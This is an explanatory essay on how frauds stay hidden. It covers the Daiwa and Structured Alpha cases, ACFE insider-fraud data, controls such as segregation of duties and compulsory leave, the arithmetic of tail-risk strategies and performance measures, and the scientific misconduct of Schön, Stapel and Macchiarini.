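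If Iguchi lost $10 million, for instance, he could sell $10 million of a customer's bonds to cover the loss. The branch's books would show no trading loss, and the customer's account would still list the bonds. Only someone who compared the custody records with an outside record would see that the bonds were gone. The shortfall also grew over time, because customers still expected interest on the bonds the branch had sold, and the branch no longer received it.

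By the middle of 1995 he had lost about $1.1 billion. Regulators had criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later, and the branch had falsely told them in writing that it had separated trading from custody. *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (FDIC, 1995), a joint statement by federal and state regulators, describes the false assurance as one of a series of actions by the branch's senior managers to deceive bank examiners.

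No control caught Iguchi. He confessed in a letter that reached Daiwa's president in July 1995, and the bank waited almost two months before telling the regulators, who then ordered it to close its American operations. When he pleaded guilty that October, he accused at least two senior managers of urging him to keep up the deception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995). Daiwa denied conspiring with him. Iguchi had good reason to spread the blame, so his account should be read with some caution, but the regulators supported him on the last two months. They stated that senior managers ordered the concealment and directed further transactions to keep the losses hidden.

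### What the fraud data show

Dixon and Daiwa were extreme cases. The largest collection of more ordinary ones is the 2026 study by ACFE, which asked certified fraud examiners about the single largest insider fraud that each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and it rose with both length of service and rank:

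| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year's service | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |

Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months against 8 for employees.

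ACFE compared organisations that had each of 18 anti-fraud controls with organisations that lacked it. All 18 went with smaller median losses, including these:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 |
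| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 |

Segregation of duties was not one of the study's 18 controls, so there is no figure for it. The nearest evidence is that examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases.

ACFE calls management review, data monitoring and surprise audits the "most effective" controls, but its data don't justify that claim. Every organisation in the study had suffered a fraud, so the comparison cannot show whether a control prevents fraud. Organisations also tend to adopt these controls together, and one that runs surprise audits is probably better managed in other ways. Having a code of conduct was associated with losses half as large, the same as for surprise audits, and it's hard to believe that a document nobody has to obey could do that by itself.

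A control can also lower the median known loss by uncovering small frauds. Suppose five firms each suffer one fraud, of $10,000, $20,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $500,000. If none of the firms has surprise audits and the two smallest frauds go unnoticed, the median known loss is $150,000. If audits then uncover all five frauds, the median falls to $100,000, even though the amounts stolen are the same.

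The controls may still be useful. Surprise audits were associated with frauds that lasted 8 months instead of 16, and an unexpected visit could plausibly cut a fraud short. To measure the effect, a company would have to assign surprise audits to some branches at random and compare their total losses with those of the other branches.

### How separation fails

Separating duties works best against someone acting alone. If 1 employee in 100 would join a fraud that needs two people, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing only once in 10,000 times. But fraudsters do not choose their accomplices at random. In 49% of ACFE's cases, two or more people worked together. The median loss was $55,000 for a single offender, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. Groups may get past more controls, or large thefts may require more people.

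The accomplice may also be outside the organisation. Suppliers made up 29% of the accomplices in these cases, and a dishonest supplier can provide a real invoice for work that nobody did. Separating staff duties does little to prevent this unless one of the staff checks that the work was done.

Checkers also fail when they rely on documents from the person they are checking, as Dixon's auditors did. Their firm, Clifton Gunderson, had provided auditing, accounting and payroll services to the town since 1988, according to Accounting Today's *CliftonLarsonAllen to Pay $35M to Settle City Lawsuit*, and was also Crundwell's personal accountant. Some of her forged invoices had no state logo or contact number, some misspelled "section", and one was dated 31 November. Devon Bruce, a lawyer for the town, argued that one phone call to the Illinois Department of Transportation would have exposed that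 invoice.

The firm answered that auditors look only at a sample of documents and that its audits did not include the tests needed to find fraud. Many audits do work this way, but the explanation is less convincing for a fraud that produced 159 false invoices. If each invoice had only a 2% chance of being sampled, the chance that the auditors saw none of them would be about 4%. More likely, they saw some and did not question them. The firm's successor paid $35.15 million to settle the town's lawsuit, while the town's bank and another accountant paid $4.85 million between them.

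The regulators who accepted Daiwa's written assurance made the same kind of mistake, as did the UBS operations staff who accepted Adoboli's explanations and the investors who trusted account statements from the swindler Bernard Madoff's own firm. A document that the agent can forge is almost no evidence of honesty, because a dishonest agent is about as likely to produce it as an honest one.

A checker who ranks below the person being checked may follow that person's instructions. Swanson could have found the secret account years earlier, but she normally requested the statements that Crundwell told her to request. Leeson's settlement staff changed prices in the books because he was their boss. ACFE's examiners blamed the override of existing controls for 19% of frauds, and a poor example from the top for 20% of frauds by owners or executives.

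A useful checker needs to understand the work, get evidence from a source other than the person being checked, and answer to a different boss. Seniority alone is not enough. Dixon's finance commissioner had authority over Crundwell, but he was a part-time official with no evident training in accounts, and he depended on her to explain them.

### Making people go away

Many concealments need constant attention. The bookkeeper has to renew her imaginary deposit, and Kerviel had to replace his false trades before anyone tried to confirm them. Compulsory leave forces the person concealing something to stop for a week or two while a colleague does the job. Job rotation moves people to new posts, which keeps them away from the old job for longer.

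In ACFE's study, only 27% of the organisations had job rotation or compulsory leave. The study counts the two as one control, so it cannot show which matters more. The median loss was $250,000 for offenders who had refused to take holidays, compared with $104,000 overall. This fits the idea that they stayed at work to protect the fraud, but long-serving and senior people may also take less leave.

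Compulsory leave exposes fraud only if the replacement does the whole job and gets the records directly from the bank. Crundwell's case is often cited in support of such leave because Swanson found the account while Crundwell was away. But Crundwell had been leaving town for horse shows for years without being caught, because her helpers kept setting the statements aside.

Rotation has a bigger drawback, because a new person takes months to learn a complicated job and may miss things that an experienced colleague would notice, as Kerviel's inexperienced new manager did. Rotation therefore suits routine jobs, such as handling payments, better than specialised ones.

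### When there is only one bookkeeper

Separating five duties could require five people, and a small organisation may have only one person to do them all. Dixon employed no accountant besides Crundwell, and its mayor was part-time. Among organisations in ACFE's data with fewer than 100 employees, 41% had management review and 8% had job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 79% and 32% of larger ones. Cheque and payment tampering was more common in the smaller organisations, at 18% of cases compared with 8%.

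The case against hiring more staff depends on whether one uses the median or the mean loss. Suppose a second clerk costs $50,000 a year and would prevent every fraud. The median loss in these small organisations was $126,000, so the clerk would be worth the money only if the organisation otherwise expected a fraud about every two and a half years, which few would. But a handful of very large thefts raised the mean loss to $1.3 million, and at that figure preventing one fraud in 26 years would justify the salary.

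The mean loss is the right figure for estimating expected cost, though the ACFE's mean is probably too high for a typical small organisation because examiners reported their largest cases. A clerk also would not prevent every fraud, so many small organisations are probably right not to hire one. Dixon was wrong not to, because Crundwell took an average of more than $2.5 million a year, enough to pay fifty clerks.

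There are cheaper ways to separate the work. *Segregation of Duties*, the Washington State Auditor's guide for local governments, suggests one for a one-person department. The employee processes invoices and prepares cheques, and someone else reviews the paperwork, then signs and mails the cheques. The employee can still prepare the bank reconciliation, but the reviewer checks it using direct online access to the account, or an original statement that the bank sends straight to the reviewer with copies of the endorsed cheques.

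This would take the reviewer perhaps a few hours a month and would defeat both versions of the bookkeeper's theft. In Dixon, the copies could have shown that cheques to "Treasurer" were going into an unfamiliar account. But a reviewer who saw statements only for the accounts on the town's list would never have seen those for the secret account. The reviewer also needs to ask the bank occasionally for every account in the organisation's name, as Swanson did by accident.

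After Crundwell's arrest, Dixon hired a new finance director, who divided the work so that no one, including herself, could complete a process alone. The mail now goes straight to City Hall.

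## When does a good track record come from hidden risk?

Kerviel had to hide his gains in 2007 because no trader with his limits could have earned so much. But a manager who sells insurance against rare events can report every gain truthfully. His colleagues can reconcile his books, and his results may look excellent for years before such an event happens. Separating duties does little to expose this risk, because the books may contain no false entries.

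### Selling insurance on the stock market

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. It works like insurance for someone who owns shares. If prices collapse, she can still sell at the strike, and the option's seller bears the loss. In return, the seller keeps the premium she paid.

Suppose that a share index stands at 1,000 and a fund sells one-month puts with a strike of 900, for a premium of 5 each. These puts are 10% "out of the money", meaning that the index has to fall by 10% before the buyer can claim anything. In most months the index stays above 900 and the fund keeps its 5. If the index falls to 700, the fund owes 200 on each put:

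*normal month: +5*

*crash: 5 − 200 = −195*

In one crash, the fund loses as much as it earns in 39 ordinary months. It can increase both its monthly income and its loss in a crash by selling more puts. With capital of 1,000, it might sell five puts and earn 2.5% a month, or about 34% a year. It would then lose 975 of its 1,000 in the crash.

If such a crash comes in 1 month out of 40, the fund only breaks even on average. But it has a 40% chance of going three years without one, which would give it a superb record.

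Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that the measured performance of such a strategy depends crucially on whether the period measured includes an extreme event. They cited press reports about Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated private fund for wealthy and institutional investors) that seems to have sold puts of this kind. Its manager had spoken of guaranteed profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks behind the options fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

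### An unskilled manager's arithmetic

How much can someone with no skill earn this way? Suppose that a manager wants to look as though he can beat the market by *r* every year. Each year he takes a bet that either returns an extra *r* or loses everything, with these odds:

*chance of ruin = r / (1 + r)*

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + r)*

The bet is fair, because on average each dollar is still worth a dollar afterwards:

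*(1 + r) × 1/(1 + r) + 0 × r/(1 + r) = 1*

With *r* = 10%, the chance of ruin is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1% a year. The manager therefore has a 62% chance of a spotless record after five years and a 39% chance after ten.

Now suppose the fund holds $100 million and charges a performance fee of 20% of any gain above the market, and the manager never has to repay this fee. For simplicity, assume the market returns nothing and the investors withdraw each year's gain. The manager then earns $2 million in every year that the bet succeeds.

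| Years | Chance of a spotless record | Fees if the fund survives | Average fees, including funds that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| 5 | 62% | $10 million | $7.6 million |
| 10 | 39% | $20 million | $12.3 million |

Since the bet is fair, the investors lose on average exactly what the manager gains. Over ten years, they pay him $12.3 million and get nothing in return.

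These mimics can easily outnumber the managers they imitate. If 100 managers out of 1,000 can really beat the market by 10% every year and the other 900 take this bet, about 347 of the 900 will have perfect records after ten years. An investor who picks a manager with a perfect record would get a mimic 78% of the time.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, proved that managers with no superior information can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can capture a sizeable part of the fees intended for skilled managers, even if investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or penalize poor results. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a paper in the Journal of Finance, likewise describes rare, very large losses as especially well suited to disguising luck as skill.

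### Capital Decimation Partners

Investors do not usually judge a fund by its returns alone. Many of them use the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966:

*Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns*

The standard deviation measures how much the returns vary, so a high ratio is supposed to mean that a fund earned a lot for the risk it took.

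To show how badly this can go wrong, Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated its results from actual market prices between January 1992 and December 1999. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, did well in those years, but the fund did far better:

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
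| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund followed a simple rule that required no forecasting. On each monthly expiry date, it sold S&P 500 puts that were about 7% out of the money and had three months or less to run. It started with $10 million and sold as many puts as its capital allowed under the exchange's margin rules.

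In August and September 1998, when Russia's default upset markets around the world, the fund lost 32% while the index lost 14%. It recovered the whole loss in the next two months and finished the year up 87%. An investor might well have taken the episode as proof that the manager could handle a crisis.

Lo's figures show that the fund's first trade could have wiped it out. In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 and took in about $1.1 million. If the index had been 20% lower when the puts expired, the fund would have owed $11.6 million, leaving a net loss of $10.5 million, more than its starting capital.

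Lo thought most sophisticated investors would recognise this trick if they saw the fund's positions, so he invented a second fund that never sells an option. It trades ordinary shares, buying more of a company as the price falls and selling as it rises, in amounts that reproduce the gains and losses of having sold a put. Its holdings would look like a bargain-hunter's. If it held 500 different shares, even an investor who could see every position would struggle to see the risk.

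Goetzmann and colleagues found that the Sharpe ratio can also undervalue real skill. They imagined a fund with an analyst for every industry, each of whom always knew which half of the industry's companies would do better over the coming year. The fund's ratio would have been only 4.26 between 1981 and 1999, because the formula counts an unusually good year as risk. Someone with no skill can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the best possible returns and accepting a small chance of a terrible one, which is roughly what an option seller does.

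### A score that punishes rare losses

The same four economists proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). In the notation of Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, slightly simplified, it is:

*Θ = 1/((1 − γ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − γ) ]*

Here *T* is the number of periods in the record, and Δt is the length of each period in years. The fund's return in period *t* is *rₜ*, the return on a safe asset is *fₜ*, and Σ sums over all the periods. γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and the economists used 2 or 3 in their examples. The score Θ is the steady yearly return, above the safe asset's, that this investor would consider as good as the fund's record.

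A higher sum in this formula means a lower score, and large losses add the most to the sum. If γ = 3, returns are yearly and the safe asset earns nothing, a year with a 10% gain adds 1/1.1², or 0.83, and a year with a 50% loss adds 1/0.5², or 4.

A fund that gains 10% in each of nine years and loses 50% in the tenth has an average return of 4% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.22, so it still looks slightly better than the safe asset. Its Θ is −6.7%, which correctly ranks the fund below the safe asset for a cautious investor. But if the record stops after the ninth year, Θ is 9.5%, the same as for a manager who earned 10% a year without risk.

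The measure is manipulation-proof only on average, over all the histories that might have happened. A manager without special information can't raise his expected score by selling insurance, because a crash lowers the score enough to offset the premiums. But an investor sees only one history, and if it contains no crash, the premiums raise the score with nothing to offset them.

The penalty can also be small when the data include the losses. For a fund whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 6%, with γ = 3, Maillard estimated that each unit of negative skewness (how far the returns lean towards large losses) raised the measured cost of risk by only about 3%. The effect was much larger for more volatile funds and higher values of γ.

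### How many clean years are enough?

If rare losses are missing from the record, the investor can still ask how common they might be. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

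*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore:

*p ≈ 3/n*

This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Years without a disaster | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
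| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Ten perfect years are thus compatible with a one-in-four chance of ruin in the eleventh. At this level of confidence, an investor would need 32 perfect years to rule out the mimic's yearly risk of 9.1%, and about 300 to show that the yearly risk is below 1%.

Looking at the results more often does not help. Sixty clean months give an upper bound of about 5% on the monthly chance of a crash, which compounds to 45% a year, the same as five clean years. Looking at more funds does not help much either if they follow a similar strategy. Ten funds that sell the same puts over the same ten years do not provide a hundred independent trials, because a single crash would hit all of them.

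Measuring the risk takes even longer than showing that it is below a certain level. Lo calculated that if a rare event has a true yearly chance of 5%, estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 years of data.

### When the buyer knows

Selling insurance is not dishonest in itself. Lo's own counterexample is catastrophe reinsurance, in which companies take on other insurers' losses from disasters. Reinsurers know how likely each type of catastrophe is and what it could cost, and they set their reserves accordingly. A reinsurer that charges $6 million a year to cover a 5% chance of a $100 million loss pays out $5 million a year on average and keeps $1 million for bearing a risk its customers don't want. In most years, its results will look just like the mimic's.

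Selling puts can be a fair business for the same reason. Nervous shareholders will pay more than the expected loss for protection from a crash, and a pension fund with a long horizon might reasonably decide to collect that extra money. But the fund has to know that it is selling crash protection, so that it can invest only what it can afford to lose and compare the manager's fee with the cost of selling the puts itself. Lo thought few investors would pay hedge-fund fees for a rule as simple as Capital Decimation Partners'.

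The law seems to draw a similar line. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued the fund manager LJM, whose strategy carried remote but extreme risks. According to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Fund Executives Charged with Misleading Investors Regarding Risks in Funds* (2021), the SEC alleged that LJM had made false statements about its stress tests and about keeping its level of risk consistent. The alleged offence was misleading investors, not using the strategy.

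### Structured Alpha

The largest recent case involved Allianz Global Investors US (AGI US), a subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz. AGI US ran 17 funds under the name Structured Alpha. At their height they held more than $11 billion, much of it from pension funds for teachers, bus drivers and other workers. Each fund tried to match an index such as the S&P 500 and to earn a few percentage points more by trading options.

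Gregoire Tournant, the funds' chief investment officer, said their managers considered themselves "risk managers first, return managers second". The funds sold options for income, but their managers also promised to buy puts that would protect investors in a crash. According to the marketing material, these puts would be 10% to 25% out of the money. Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that Tournant compared the strategy to insurance.

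In late 2015 the hedges became more expensive, and buying them would have reduced the returns and the fees. The Justice Department's 2022 indictment alleged that Tournant told Trevor Taylor, the other lead manager, to buy cheaper ones, in large enough numbers to pass the stress test that AGI US's risk staff used. From February 2018 the hedges averaged 30% to 50% out of the money, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*. If the index fell by a third and stayed there until the options expired, hedges at the promised distance would pay out, but hedges 45% out of the money would expire worthless.

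Tournant, Taylor and a third manager, Stephen Bond-Nelson, then changed the documents that would have shown this. The *Statement of Facts* and the SEC (2022) give examples:

| Figure | True value | Value after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Projected loss in a market crash | −42.15% | −4.15% |
| Another projected loss | −30.82% | −15.41% |
| Another projected loss | −30.95% | −10.95% |
| A fund's actual return on 24 August 2015 | −18.26% | −9.26% |
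| Distance of one hedge from the market price | −45.01% | −24.71% |

Tournant and Bond-Nelson changed the first figure by deleting a 2. They altered more than 75 risk reports, which went to six investors and to four consultants who advised about 35 others. For one potential investor, who went on to invest, Tournant relabeled 31 of a fund's 576 positions from options it had sold to options it had bought, making sources of risk look like protection.

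In August 2015, the fund lost 18% in one day, a warning that an investor who asked for daily returns should have been able to see. Tournant halved the reported loss and reduced the reported gains on the surrounding days to compensate. So this was partly a case of false records, although the trades and the profits were real.

He also told investors that Allianz was a "master cop" that monitored every position he took, but nobody at AGI US was responsible for checking whether the hedges matched the marketing. An affiliated company, whose staff had no stake in the funds' performance, produced accurate daily risk reports, but the portfolio managers altered copies before investors received them. An investor who got the report directly from that company would have seen the real numbers.

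Other people in Tournant's group knew that he and Bond-Nelson were changing figures. The two men said they were correcting back-office errors, which was believable because the back office did make errors. In 2017 internal auditors found out-of-date risk figures in the sales material and called for a thorough review, but they gave the job to product specialists in the same group, whose pay depended on the funds' performance. The group had only eleven employees by 2020, but it brought in about a quarter of AGI US's revenue.

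When the pandemic hit the markets in February and March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion, including $3.2 billion of the money investors had put in. Some lost over 90% of their value, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022). That summer the SEC opened an investigation and requested documents. AGI US's own lawyers then asked Bond-Nelson why the investors' risk reports differed from the originals, so they could explain it to the SEC. The indictment says that Tournant had him give them a false technical explanation.

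The Justice Department's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged* reports that Bond-Nelson and Taylor pleaded guilty in March 2022. AGI US agreed to plead guilty to securities fraud that May, and Tournant pleaded guilty to two counts of investment adviser fraud in June 2024. Prosecutors asked for at least seven years in prison for Tournant, but the judge gave him 18 months of home confinement, partly because of his poor health.

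She also set the investors' loss at zero for sentencing purposes. According to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Allianz Fund Manager Avoids Jail Over $3 Billion Collapse* (2024), she held that prosecutors had not shown that the billions in losses were directly tied to his lies. A defence expert had blamed the pandemic and other factors outside his control. The harm from hidden risk is generally hard to calculate. The funds would probably have lost money in March 2020 even with the promised hedges, so the harm from the deception is the difference between that loss and the actual one. But zero is almost certainly too low, because the missing hedges were meant to limit losses in exactly this situation, and some investors would presumably have stayed away had they seen the true reports.

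### Paying managers later

The Structured Alpha funds charged no fixed management fee. They took 30% of each quarter's return above the index, subject to a high-water mark, which means that after a loss the manager earns no further performance fee until the investor has recovered. But the manager keeps the fees from before the loss, and after a collapse there may be no fund left in which to recover, so these terms align the manager's interests with the investor's less than they seem to.

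Firms can go further by deferring bonuses for some years or by using clawbacks to recover money already paid. Suppose the mimic's investors withhold all of his fees for five years and pay him nothing if the fund collapses in that time. He then has a 62% chance of receiving $10 million, for an average of $6.2 million, compared with $7.6 million without the deferral. The deferral reduces his expected pay by only 18%, and an honest manager would have to wait just as long to be paid.

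A penalty is limited by what the manager owns. If the mimic has $5 million and would forfeit all of it in a crash, he still expects to gain about $1.4 million in the first year. He would break even only if he stood to lose $20 million. Investors could demand a deposit of that size, but it would also exclude skilled managers who don't have the money or who fear losing it to bad luck.

Deferring Tournant's pay for three years from the end of each year would have held back his $13 million for 2019 until after the funds collapsed. But the crash came more than four years after the change in hedging, so he would already have received his pay for 2015 and 2016. After his criminal conviction, the courts recovered $17.6 million from him through forfeiture, less than 30% of the more than $60 million that AGI US had paid him since 2014. The SEC (2025) reported that final judgments were entered against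 all three managers that November, and that forfeitures in the criminal cases already covered the money they owed.

The company fared much worse than he did. The funds' investors had paid more than $550 million in fees, but AGI US and Allianz paid about $6 billion in penalties and restitution. Liability on this scale gives an employer a strong reason to check a star manager's hedges, and checking them would have cost AGI US very little. The investors recovered much of what they had lost, but only because the funds belonged to one of the world's largest insurers. An independent hedge fund would probably have gone bankrupt before repaying that much.

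## How did celebrated scientists and surgeons pass off invented results?

An investor in Structured Alpha could have asked an affiliated company for the original risk reports, but a reader of a scientific paper can usually get the instrument readings, questionnaires or patient notes only from the author. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, the psychologist Diederik Stapel and the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini all became famous for results that official inquiries later judged fabricated or falsified. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics student, impressed senior economists with data that his university later said it had no confidence in.

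### What referees and co-authors take on trust

Before a journal accepts a paper, its editor normally sends it to two or three experts, called referees, for peer review. They check whether the method could answer the question, the analysis is right and the conclusions follow. They usually work unpaid and from the manuscript alone, without visiting the laboratory, calling survey respondents or examining patients. Referees are therefore much better at catching faulty reasoning than invented data.

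Co-authors are closer to the work, but each may understand only one part of it. A chemist who grows crystals for an experiment may not be able to judge the electrical measurements a colleague makes on them. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, the inquiry into Schön's work, found no widely accepted standard for what co-authors should check. They rejected the view that every author is responsible for the whole paper, which seems reasonable, since people collaborate because none of them can do everything alone. But it means that when a paper has several authors, all but one may have taken the results on trust.

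### Schön: experiments that nobody else saw

Schön worked at Bell Labs, the American research laboratory where physicists had invented the transistor. In February 2000 he and his colleagues reported in the journal Science that they had made normally non-conducting molecules behave like semiconductors. The paper caused an immediate stir, according to Salon's *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002). Many more papers followed, and at his peak he was publishing about one every eight days. Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?* reports that some physicists considered a Nobel prize a formality, even though he made his devices with an ordinary coating machine and plenty of laboratories had better equipment.

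Schön reported results that physicists had been hoping for. Engineers had spent decades shrinking the transistor, for example, and he announced one made from a single molecule. Some of his curves also agreed closely with theory because he had calculated them from its equations. He admitted to the inquiry that he had often used mathematical functions in place of measurements, and said he did this to give a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed.

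Working alone, Schön made almost all the devices, measured them and processed the data. Beasley and colleagues found that no co-author or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. He had deleted nearly all the raw data files, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. The devices had broken or been thrown away, and the coating machine no longer produced the remarkable results.

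Other laboratories failed to repeat his experiments, but this was weaker evidence against him than it sounds. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of reproducing a real but difficult result, and a 5% chance of appearing to reproduce an invented one. Each failure multiplies the odds that the result was invented by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Five independent failures would raise the probability of invention from 0.1% to only about 2.4%.

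A failed replication is even weaker evidence against a result when people admire the experimenter. *Fakethrough*, a history thesis on the case (Fischer, 2024), describes how news of Schön's "near magical abilities" spread. If people believe that an ordinary laboratory has only a 10% chance of repeating a genuine result, each failure multiplies the odds that the result is false by just 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. Physicists who thought Schön was a genius therefore had good reason to blame themselves when they couldn't repeat his results.

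Managers at Bell Labs heard about some problems with Jan Hendrik Schön's work in autumn 2001. They put these down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. The following spring, physicists noticed that graphs in two of his Science papers and one Nature paper looked alike, as Durrani (2002) reported in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*. Real measurements contain random scatter, which is practically never the same in two different experiments.

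Schön said the duplicated graphs were honest mistakes, made by pasting in the wrong file. The investigators could test this even without his raw data, because electronic drafts of many of the papers still contained the numbers behind the figures. They found that he had reused single curves, and even pieces of curves, to represent different materials. In one figure, on superconductivity in a plastic called polythiophene, identical curves appeared several times. Schön could not explain this repetition, which pasting in the wrong file would not produce.

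The committee investigating Schön examined 24 allegations, including that he had substituted data and reported results that were too precise for a real experiment or contradicted known physics. It found misconduct in 16 cases, considered six troubling but unproven, and found no clear connection to a publication in the other two. Bell Labs fired Schön in September 2002. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct, but could not decide whether one of them had met his professional responsibilities.

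### Stapel: the professor who collected the data himself

Stapel was a professor of social psychology in the Netherlands, first at Groningen and then at Tilburg. He reported striking findings about everyday behaviour, including that eating meat makes people selfish.

Diederik Stapel first developed an experiment with a student or colleague, and the real preparation could take months. He then took over handing out the questionnaires, according to DutchNews' *Stapel's reign of error* (2011). He came back with invented results. Some of the schools he said he was visiting did not exist, and neither did the research assistants who were supposed to help him there, according to The Manitoban's *Breach of integrity*, which cites the first official findings.

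Only he was allowed to collect the data and see how it came in. University Post, a Danish university newspaper, reports that he kept others off his computer by saying they might give it a virus. A busy student may well have seen this as generosity, since collecting questionnaires is dull work. The student had helped design the study and would analyse the results, so data collection was the only step they didn't see. The University of Groningen (2011) blamed the late discovery on his manipulative style and abuse of his position, and found that his PhD students knew nothing of the fraud.

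In August 2011 three young researchers in his own department reported their suspicions, and Tilburg suspended him in September. Three universities then set up committees, which went through everything he had published. Willem Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, gave the totals in a letter after the final report:

| Examined or found | Number |
|---|---|
| Publications examined | 137 |
| Fraudulent papers | 55 |
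| Further papers with serious evidence of fraud | 10 |
| Doctoral dissertations at least partly fraudulent | 10 |

Stapel's earliest confirmed fraud dated from 2004. The committees did not think his cunning fully explained his seven years of success. They wrote that "the critical function of science has failed at all levels", according to DutchNews' *Report into fraudulent researcher damns lack of critical culture* (2012). They also criticised what they called sloppy science, research that was not fraudulent but fell below normal standards of method.

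Some psychologists resented this. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, accused the committees of hindsight bias. The committee members knew most of the research was fraudulent when they read it, while the journals' referees were judging work by a star with an unblemished reputation. This is a fair defence of the referees, who saw one manuscript at a time. It is less convincing for colleagues who worked beside Stapel for years and could have asked to meet one of the assistants or visit one of the schools.

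His students suffered most. *Whistleblowers in the Netherlands, Flawed science* (2013), a blog post that reprints the final report's foreword, describes how their publications suddenly became worthless. They kept their degrees, but a young researcher needs publications to get a job.

### Macchiarini: real operations, false recoveries

Macchiarini operated on his patients in front of colleagues who admired his technique, but his account of how the patients did afterwards was false.

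In 2008, in Barcelona, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini replaced part of a patient's airway with a specially prepared windpipe from a dead donor. The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a report describing the operation as a success. Two years later, Karolinska Institutet (KI), a Swedish medical university, recruited him jointly with the separate Karolinska University Hospital. In their external inquiry, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016) found that KI had received strikingly negative references, including doubts about his research and a warning that his CV contained falsehoods. The vice-chancellor, who had initiated the recruitment, saw only a general summary of the references and did not ask for more.

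From 2011 to 2013 Macchiarini gave three patients in Stockholm synthetic windpipes coated with their own bone marrow cells, which were supposed to help turn the plastic into a working airway. Nobody had tested this combination of material, cells and drugs in live animals, according to Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), an inquiry the hospital commissioned from the physician Kjell Asplund.

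The first patient, a 36-year-old man from Iceland, had his operation in June 2011. He recovered well enough to go home and finish his PhD. In November, Macchiarini and his co-authors described the case in The Lancet. That same month, the patient had to return to the hospital with worsening symptoms. He died in January 2014, and the autopsy found that the windpipe had come loose.

The second patient had his transplant in November 2011 and died suddenly four months later. The third, a 22-year-old woman, received her first synthetic windpipe in 2012 and another in 2013, when the first began to collapse. She needed years of hospital care and died in March 2017. Asplund thought the rosy description of the first patient's progress might have stopped colleagues from questioning the later transplants.

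The hospital stopped the transplants in 2013 and ended Macchiarini's employment there that November, but KI extended his contract without first evaluating his work. Heckscher and colleagues found that his department had asked him to describe his own work, translated his answer and used it in the proposal for the extension.

In 2014 four doctors at Karolinska University Hospital complained that the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini's papers did not match his patients' medical records. Three of them had co-authored some of the papers. Unlike referees, the doctors could compare the papers with the records, but the first response was to ask whether they had opened those records unlawfully. Kjell Asplund, who led an inquiry into the case, thought this could look like an attempt to repress whistleblowers. Upworthy Science's *Researchers Behaving Badly* reports that the doctors later described the retaliation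 they had suffered.

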